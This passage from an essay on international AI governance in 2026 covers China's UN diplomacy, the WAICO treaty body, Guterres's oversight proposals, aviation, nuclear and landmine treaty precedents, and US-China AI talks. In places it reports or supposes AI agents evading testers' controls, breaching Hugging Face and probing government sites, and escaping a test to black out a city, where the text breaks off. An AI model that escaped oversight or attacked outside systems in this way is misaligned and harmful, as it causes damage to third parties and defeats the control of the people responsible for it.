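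Fu also opposed rival blocs on safety grounds, saying they lead to fragmented technical standards and incompatible systems, and so put global security in "serious jeopardy". His argument is plausible for some kinds of cooperation. For example, if American and Chinese laboratories test for dangerous capabilities by different methods, neither government can easily interpret the other's results.

It is much less convincing as a case for selling China more chips. Two countries can share a testing standard while one refuses to sell hardware to the other, and more chips would let Chinese developers train larger models but would not make those models safer. American officials would add that the same chips have military uses. China also does not apply the principle evenly, since it requires export licences for some of the rare earths that foreign manufacturers depend on.

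Still, because the diffusion framework sorted countries into tiers, even governments that have no dispute with the United States have reason to dislike such controls. China is offering them a principle under which no country could rank them in this way.

### Equal weight for development and security

The 2023 Initiative opens with the principle that governments should give development and security equal weight. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the principle covers accidents and loss of control as well as crime, foreign threats and, in Chinese official usage, political stability.

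Xi takes these dangers more seriously in public than Trump does. In Shanghai he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". According to The Nation, he compared the technology to a powerful horse that still needs a rider.

Giving development and security equal weight doesn't settle any hard case. Suppose a laboratory has a model that would raise productivity across the economy but sometimes evades its testers' controls. A government could cite development to release the model or security to withhold it, and claim to be following the principle either way. To decide, states would need an agreed test and someone with the authority to apply it. China has not proposed giving any international body such authority over Chinese companies.

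### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. States signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, making WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and "global governance" on AI, and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

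Guterres attended the signing, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. This gave WAICO some standing, but it is a treaty organisation outside the UN, and the General Assembly neither created it nor supervises it. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that WAICO is to treat the UN as the central platform for its work, and that the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty's official copy and records who has joined.

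Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed on the first day. The list published by the Russian broadcaster 360.ru has twelve Asian countries, ten African ones, four from Latin America and the Caribbean (Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela) and three from Europe (Belarus, Russia and Serbia). Some of these states are close partners of China, but Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large democracies with independent foreign policies. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, as The Business Times pointed out. India, which had joined Pax Silica, is not on the list either.

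Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed at the end of July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to it, so each government also has to ratify or otherwise accept it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement without reservations on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes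 effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the treaty may not yet be in force for the other signatories.

WAICO's tasks are mostly practical. According to Interfax, the Russian government listed WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making AI products work together and encouraging open-source development. Members are also to share experience, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and teaching. Guo said WAICO would focus on cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the Global South.

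According to the news site Zakon.kz, Kazakhstan's government said the draft agreement covers common approaches to governance, standards and safe development "exclusively for civilian purposes". WAICO therefore excludes military AI, as do the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

The foreign ministry's account of the agreement mentions no power to inspect laboratories, license models or punish a member, and it does not explain how members vote or who pays. The voting and funding rules will show how far China applies its principle of equal standing in an organisation it hosts. If each member has one vote and China pays most of the budget, the other members could outvote China but might hesitate for fear of losing its money. If decisions need consensus, China can block any decision it opposes.

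WAICO could have influence through technical standards even without formal powers. A standard may specify how an AI system exchanges data with other software, or which tests it must pass before a hospital or ministry buys it. If WAICO's members adopted standards modelled on Chinese products, Chinese companies could sell to all of them with few changes, while American companies would have to adapt their products. The members would also benefit if the standards were good, because products that work together are cheaper to buy and easier to replace.

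China has tried to recruit WAICO members beyond its usual partners. In October 2026 the European Commission told national experts that Beijing had invited it to join, according to a Brussels news outlet cited by Zerkalo.az. The EU already belongs to Pax Silica. The next month Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, wrote that he welcomed other countries, including the United States, to WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. WAICO might become a universal body if every state can join on the same terms, but about four-fifths of UN members have not signed, and no other WAICO member comes close to China in frontier AI.

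### Consent to talks and consent to inspection

China supports a UN forum. In September 2025 its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed the Assembly's decision to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as "a significant step forward" (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). A day earlier he had told the Security Council that the world "urgently needs" a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). China also sponsored an Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024.

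The Chinese documents go further in places. In the 2023 Initiative, China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, which the Trump administration flatly opposes. In the 2025 Action Plan, it calls for systems to test and evaluate AI risks and for countries to share information about threats. Those proposals are close to what Guterres asked of the leading AI countries in September 2026. China has also agreed to the incident channel with the United States.

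None of this would let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories, and neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan offers such access. At the Council in 2026, Fu said that technology companies should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", but did not say that an international body should regulate them. A country's own authorities can do that. China could support an international institution that publishes guidelines, trains officials and collects reports, and still refuse to let it check whether those reports are true.

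China's wider doctrine makes that refusal easy to justify. Sovereign equality is the first of the five principles in Xi's Global Governance Initiative, a general programme for reforming international institutions announced in September 2025. Chinese diplomats can cite it both to demand a seat for every state and to refuse inspectors China has not invited. But a state can consent to inspections by treaty without losing its sovereignty, and China has accepted international inspectors under some weapons treaties. It has not offered to do so for frontier AI.

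China may also have a practical reason to hold back. Inspectors checking a limit on computing power would probably have to count the chips in Chinese data centres, and Washington would learn from the count how well its export controls were working. While those controls remain, Chinese officials could see inspection as helping the United States to tighten them.

Slowing AI development, as Amodei and others urged in September 2026, would go directly against Chinese policy. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government wants more than 90% of the country to be using new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2030, according to the legal publisher Chambers. China's initiatives do not include a pause in development or a limit on AI capabilities. Fu asked the Council for more cooperation, more open-source development and faster shared progress.

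China has a further reason to object because it has less computing power than the United States. If all countries had frozen their computing power at 2025 levels, the United States would have kept its fivefold lead over China. A Chinese official could fear that common limits would make that lead permanent, just as Trump fears that they would end it. Both countries might accept a limit set above what either has now. Such a limit would hardly slow anyone at first, and its value would depend on whether they kept to it once they reached it.

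### AI rules inside China

China's domestic law is some of the best evidence on whether Beijing's concern about AI is genuine. China has regulated generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) since August 2023, when its interim measures on these services took effect. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators may also inspect providers, which must then explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work.

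Chinese lawmakers added the first provisions on AI safety to the country's Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, which Chambers described as a new phase in the maturing of Chinese regulation. The government therefore accepts that AI companies should be open to inspection, but only by Chinese officials.

But these rules are weaker evidence about frontier risk than they first appear. The 2023 measures require AI content to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the system exists to control what people in China can read and say. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is a political problem for the Party but no danger to other countries. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very capable model for internal use without falling under them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can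 do damage before they are released to the public.

Chinese officials and scientists have also discussed dangers that have little to do with censorship. In a safety framework published in September 2024, a Chinese standards committee listed the possibility that AI will one day escape human control, copy itself and seek power. The framework is guidance and sets no limit on training.

Several prominent Chinese researchers have gone further. In 2024 Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, co-wrote an article in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio, now a co-chair of the Scientific Panel. They wanted governments to be ready to license frontier AI development and to halt it if a model showed worrying capabilities. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing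 also agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

These scientists show that concern about extreme risks is not limited to the United States and Europe. Some of them have advised the Chinese government, but they do not speak for it. They want powers to halt AI development, while the government has asked for faster adoption. Bengio holds similar views and has not persuaded the US government.

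### Shared rules or Chinese influence

Observers disagree about why China promotes the UN. Those who think Beijing is sincere can point to its domestic regulation, its scientists' warnings and the consistency of its position since 2023. China also has an interest in safety, because a model that escaped its operators or helped a terrorist make a pathogen would threaten China wherever the model was built. Common rules could also give China some influence over American laboratories, which it cannot regulate.

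Others see a strategy for gaining power. Johnson (2025) argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, is a top priority for the Party. In his view, success would close the gap with American companies and let the Party build its methods of control into the systems China exports. The East Asian Institute in Singapore similarly concluded in January 2026 that China was using its Action Plan to shape international norms, especially in the Global South, while still short of advanced chips.

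Johnson's evidence concerns what China wants to build and does not show that its interest in common rules is insincere. American companies are also racing towards AGI, and the heads of two of them asked the Security Council for international cooperation. The chip shortage is more telling, because it gives China a direct stake in the principles it promotes. The American controls work much better when other governments join in, especially those of countries where chips and chip-making equipment are made. If most UN members saw such controls as discrimination against developing countries, taking part would become politically harder for these governments, even though no resolution could force them to stop.

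WAICO can serve a similar purpose in trade. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, said openly that membership would help promote Russian AI products in foreign markets, Interfax reported. China has far more to sell than Russia, and Chinese officials have probably thought of this too.

China's financial support for the UN's AI bodies has also fallen short of its praise for them. China was not among the Scientific Panel's donors in July 2026, when it was preparing to open its own organisation in Shanghai. The United States was not a donor either, but it had never claimed that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance.

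Both explanations are probably true to some extent. A government can fear an AI accident and also want more chips, and American support for the 2024 Assembly resolution was also partly self-interested. For other states, China's motives matter less than what it will do when a shared rule requires it to give something up. So far it has mostly supported measures that demand little of it, such as discussion, training and voluntary standards. Inviting the United States to join WAICO also required little of it, because the Trump administration was very unlikely to accept. China would send a stronger signal by giving the Scientific Panel unpublished safety results from its leading laboratories, which it could do without waiting for Washington, a treaty or an end to the chip controls.

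## The case for a universal body, with or without the two powers

Supporters of a universal body point out that AI can harm people far from the country that built it. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website is one example. Defences can also come from abroad. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company relied on a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Yoshua Bengio, the Scientific Panel's co-chair, told the same meeting that the threat was one "that none can contain alone".

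The argument for universal membership is strong for incident reports and misuse but weaker, for now, for limits on training. Training limits that applied only to the United States and China would cover about 90% of the known computing power, although companies could move their training to a country outside the rules. Wider membership matters more once a model exists. A criminal can use it from any country, an escaped agent can turn up on a server anywhere, and the first government to notice a problem may have no AI developers of its own.

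### The 118 states outside the main initiatives

Fairness is another argument for a universal body. In October 2023 Guterres appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to study how the world should govern the technology. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven leading initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The G7 countries had taken part in all seven, while 118 states, about three-fifths of the UN's membership, had taken part in none.

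Most of these initiatives were voluntary, so being absent had few legal consequences, but the absent states missed a chance to shape ideas that often end up in technical standards and national legislation. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and a co-chair of the Global Dialogue, told Hindustan Times that the AI divide includes unequal "ability to influence the standards that will affect everyone".

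In November 2026 the Scientific Panel issued a brief on the value of testing AI systems in local languages, many of which models handle less well and less safely, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Richer countries have a selfish reason to care about this testing, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and an attacker can choose which language to use.

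The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which the Assembly later created. It also proposed an exchange for technical standards and a fund for poorer countries. It considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce but did not yet recommend one, though it thought states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. That was almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and a supporter of an agency could reasonably argue that it is time to reconsider.

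### Requests for standards and requests for a regulator

The Center on International Cooperation noted that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), the firms' leaders pleaded with the UN at the Council that week to regulate the technology somehow. But most of what they asked for would not need a regulator.

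Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier systems, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the United Kingdom would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

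An office that publishes standards and collects reports cannot stop a company from training a model. Amodei asked for something beyond publishing standards and collecting reports when he called for ways to verify that states were keeping their commitments, because someone would have to look at what a state or its companies were doing.

Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for frontier AI licensing, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing needs a regulator that can refuse a licence, but that regulator could be national, with governments agreeing internationally on the conditions for a licence.

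France used the strongest language. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the international community "must now regulate AI" as it had regulated the atom. The comparison suggests international inspectors, but the declaration France produced in November leaves oversight to national authorities.

Finland and Norway came closest to proposing a new institution. On 21 September their leaders, Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders endorsed the call, including those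 of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States or China.

Convening states could be useful, even if it sounds like the mildest of these functions, because no international official now has a duty to call governments together if a laboratory builds a model that could plan a pandemic. The sponsors left the choice of which capabilities would trigger a meeting to later negotiations, and even then only the developer might know that its model had reached a threshold.

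The companies have asked for stronger government powers at home. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Amodei proposed independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, a power he had not asked the Security Council to create.

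David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning industry control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion, that oversight should be public. She objected in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that an industry-run standards body would let companies decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Her objection would also apply to a UN body that relied on the companies for its tests, data and experts, as the Panel might have to.

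### Guterres's call for common baselines and independent oversight

Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, made his most ambitious proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, which he wanted member states to develop within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply it.

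The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He wanted the framework backed by "credible and independent oversight" and said AI companies should be accountable in the same way as the makers of aircraft and medicines.

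A baseline sets a minimum that each government can exceed. Guterres did not assume that one model would suit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He had argued in February that incompatible policies and standards would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides", as quoted in allAfrica's *Science-Led Governance of AI Can Help Power Sustainable Development*. Fu Cong also complained about fragmented standards in September, so China might support this part of the proposal.

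"Independent oversight" is much harder to agree on. Governments keep control of regulation if national agencies do the overseeing, but if an international body does it with powers that states must accept, the framework becomes binding oversight and Kratsios's worry about "drift" looks more reasonable. Guterres does not seem to have publicly chosen between these options. Vagueness may help start talks, but his successor will have to settle the question before any government can know what it is being asked to sign.

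### What an AI agency would ask states to give up

People who propose an AI agency usually compare it to an existing organisation. Their proposals differ most in how much power the agency would take from governments.

| Model | Existing example | What a state gives up | What a state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Some money and staff time | The freedom to ignore the findings |
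| Standards with national enforcement | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Some freedom to write its own rules | Control over its own companies |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Some control over who sees its sites and records | The final decision on what to build, within the treaty |
| International licensing | International Seabed Authority, for mining beyond national waters | The final decision on what its companies may do | The right to stay out of the treaty or leave it |

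The Scientific Panel follows the first model, which requires almost nothing of states, but a state may still refuse to take part. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC, even though the IPCC cannot limit any country's emissions.

In civil aviation, ICAO's members agree on international standards, and national authorities apply them to airlines, pilots and airports. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which founded ICAO, lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation. ICAO audits the national authorities but cannot ground an aircraft. Much of the pressure to comply comes from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards, and if one doesn't, that country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States.

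Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues adapted this system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would withhold chips and other inputs from those countries. Each government would police its own companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see a laboratory's secrets.

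That makes the aviation model easier for the two powers to accept than the nuclear one. But an auditor can learn only a limited amount from a national regulator that depends on what developers choose to share. Aviation standards also improved because investigators studied crashes. A similar approach would work for AI failures that a society can survive and learn from, which may not include the worst ones.

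The nuclear model would let outsiders see directly what a state is doing, so it is better suited to rivals who distrust each other's regulators. But governments would have to open some of their most valuable and secret facilities. Most of the September requests would fit within the aviation model, though those from Amodei and from Finland and Norway include verification, so they could require parts of the nuclear model.

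International licensing would take the most power from states, and its nearest precedent is discouraging. The International Seabed Authority issues contracts for seabed minerals in areas that belong to no country. The United States never joined the treaty that created it, and in April 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up American permits for mining in the same areas.

### Treaties begun without the great powers

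If Washington and Beijing both refuse to join, other states can still write a treaty and leave it open for the two to join later. The best-known precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines. After UN arms talks failed to produce a ban, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

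The Mine Ban Treaty achieved a great deal without the United States and China. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. The United States has hardly used them since 1991 and has paid for much of the world's mine clearance, although its policy has changed from one president to the next.

But countries threatened by a non-member found membership harder to justify. Russia laid mines on a huge scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, eight months before the Finnish president helped launch the Call for Control.

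A country that limits its own AI companies is still exposed to dangerous models from California or Hangzhou, whereas one that clears its own minefields makes its people safer even if China keeps a large stockpile of mines. Most countries also have no frontier developer to limit. Without the two powers, an AI treaty would mainly help its members test the systems they import, warn each other of incidents and agree on what they will buy.

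The Council of Europe's AI convention shows what can happen when negotiators make concessions to a great power. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join must assess AI's risks to human rights, give people a way to challenge certain harmful decisions, and report to a conference of the parties. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members.

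The United States helped negotiate the convention, while China took no part. The convention lets each government choose whether to apply its rules to private companies or deal with them by other means. It excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The Biden administration signed it on the first day, but the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it. Other members are therefore left with a text that is weak on the companies and internal tests that matter most for frontier AI.

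France has tried to involve the companies directly. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders as signatories.

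The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). It sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks enforcement power. The French presidency's statement gave no timetable or sanctions either, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Still, three of the largest American AI companies, which could not have signed a treaty among states, made promises to foreign governments without waiting for their own.

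### Markets, chips and reputation

Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before selling in signatories' markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off a model in an emergency.

The EU's AI Act already requires any company that offers the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based, to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules can also help people outside the EU, because developers usually sell the same model in many countries. A developer that fixes a dangerous flaw for European customers has little reason to leave it in place for everyone else.

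An AI company could easily do without customers in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but it would find it harder to give up the EU, Japan, India and Brazil together. Those countries would also suffer if they shut out the best models, and more so as their hospitals and businesses come to depend on those models. The American government might also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

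Market rules also apply mainly when a company offers its product, which is too late to prevent accidents during testing. They are also hard to enforce on Chinese open-weight models, since the developer may have no office or customers in the country that sets the rules. A government could forbid its banks and ministries to use an untested model, but it would struggle to stop criminals from using it.

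Controls on chip-making could in principle constrain companies before they train a model. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, which makes other essential equipment, are both on the Dutch government's list of Paris signatories. They could demand that chips made with their machines go only to developers that follow the treaty.

This is unlikely to work against the United States. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington influence over their export. TSMC makes chips for American companies and is based in Taiwan, which relies on American arms. Taiwan, where much of the world's most advanced chip-making takes place, is also not a UN member, so an organisation open only to UN members would exclude its government.

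The main equipment-making countries already restrict sales to China, so they have less left to threaten. They could instead offer to relax some controls if Chinese developers accepted outside checks. That might interest Beijing more than another declaration, but it would probably need American consent, and Washington would have to believe the checks were worth more than the controls.

Reputation is a weaker incentive, though other governments can use it with little effort. A hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that has passed independent tests, and some researchers may not want to work for a company that refuses them. Competition can easily outweigh these concerns. Ramos recalled that in 2023 hundreds of people, including Elon Musk, called for a pause, but the race continued.

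Reputational pressure may affect the Chinese government more than it affects individual companies. Beijing has told developing countries for three years that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. If most of them joined a UN-based body that required incident reports, China would have trouble explaining why it had stayed out. The American government has promised no such support for the UN, so the same pressure would affect Washington much less.

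## The case for a US–China agreement first

Trump's condition for accepting guardrails on AI is that they must not put the United States behind China, and only China can meet it. People who think a universal regime has to wait for a US–China agreement begin their argument with this condition. Limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the two countries, which had about nine-tenths of the known computing power in 2025. Neither wants to restrain its own companies while the other's carry on, and neither would let a majority of the General Assembly write the limits. Each therefore needs a commitment from the other before it can make any to other countries.

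Once the United States and China had made commitments to each other, other states could join a treaty whose hardest clauses already had both countries' support. The two governments could press for it together, and neither would have much reason to veto it in the Security Council. Bilateral talks would also let them discuss matters they would never raise in front of 191 other governments, such as a failed safety test at one of their laboratories.

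Trump's conduct in November 2026 gives the argument some support. He again rejected global regulation in the week he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

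### How two rivals drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together during the Cold War, then opened it to all other countries. The idea came from the UN, where the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961 calling for an agreement to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. In 1965 each superpower proposed its own draft, and the Assembly set out principles for the treaty, including a fair balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

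The two drafts conflicted over West Germany. Washington had proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several member countries, which Moscow saw as a way to give the West Germans some control of nuclear weapons. The Americans let the plan drop, and by the end of 1966 the negotiators had privately agreed on the core of the treaty, which was that states with nuclear weapons would not hand them to anyone and other states would not acquire them. On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva that they jointly chaired. They had not yet agreed on the article on inspections, so they left it blank and filled it in the following January.

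Other governments still had time to change the text. The 1967 drafts mentioned nuclear disarmament only in the non-binding preamble, but Mexico and others won an article that obliges every party to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. They also obtained firmer promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and an initial term of 25 years rather than an unlimited one. The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it opened for signature on 1 July. Many members probably benefited most from their neighbours also agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons.

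Resentment of the NPT is as old as the treaty. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1 January 1967, and forbids them to all other members. India took part in the Geneva talks but refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Many non-nuclear states that did sign complain that the five have not met their disarmament obligations. China initially denounced the treaty as a superpower plot to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and joined only in 1992. Its ambassador to the UN now makes a similar complaint about AI.

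The problem with using this precedent for frontier AI is that the NPT mainly restrained countries other than the two that drafted it. A close copy would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while everyone else promised not to build any. The two powers might agree to that fairly easily, but most of the danger would remain in American and Chinese laboratories.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a better match in this respect, because it restrained the countries that wrote it. After years of failed talks on a complete ban, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks, and the treaty was opened to all states that August. The three countries gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept the right to test underground and went on developing new warheads. France and China stayed out and continued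 testing in the atmosphere for years. A first US–China agreement on AI might look much like this, with both countries giving up some dangerous practice they could do without.

### AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to hold them the previous November, when they discussed AI risks at a summit in Woodside, California. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found "very limited consensus" in the Chinese account and no material outcome. That August, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing, and the Chinese press release suggested that a second round of AI talks would follow. That round does not seem to have taken place before Biden left office.

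When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they made more progress than their officials had, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding, and probably neither country was planning to hand that decision to a machine. But the statement was specific, and both governments published it.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would start a dialogue, according to South China Morning Post (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, observed that in describing the summit as a whole, Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, and called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

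The new dialogue held its first session in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials behind it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, also handle trade. In 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva instead, as reported in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent and He have easy access to their presidents, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt talks about safety.

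Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly the same. The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
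| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Limits on AI (November) | Trump: "joint guardrails", without details | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |
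| Human control (November) | Bessent: a human must be involved in major military action | AI must always remain under human control |

The difference between "SI" and "AI" matters little as long as Washington uses "SI" to mean all AI. If a later administration reserved "SI" for the most advanced systems, the American text would cover very few incidents, while the Chinese text would still cover all of them.

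It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun by establishing the dialogue, and that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI on the margins of an economic summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange, although the two presidents are unlikely to have compared testing methods. By early December neither government seems to have announced a separate working session, with a date or a list of participants.

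### An alert on the incident channel

An alert between the two powers might involve incidents like those of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into several outside systems. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

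Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American laboratory and enter the control systems of a Chinese power company. The company's engineers see strange commands coming from rented servers in Singapore, and part of a city loses electricity.

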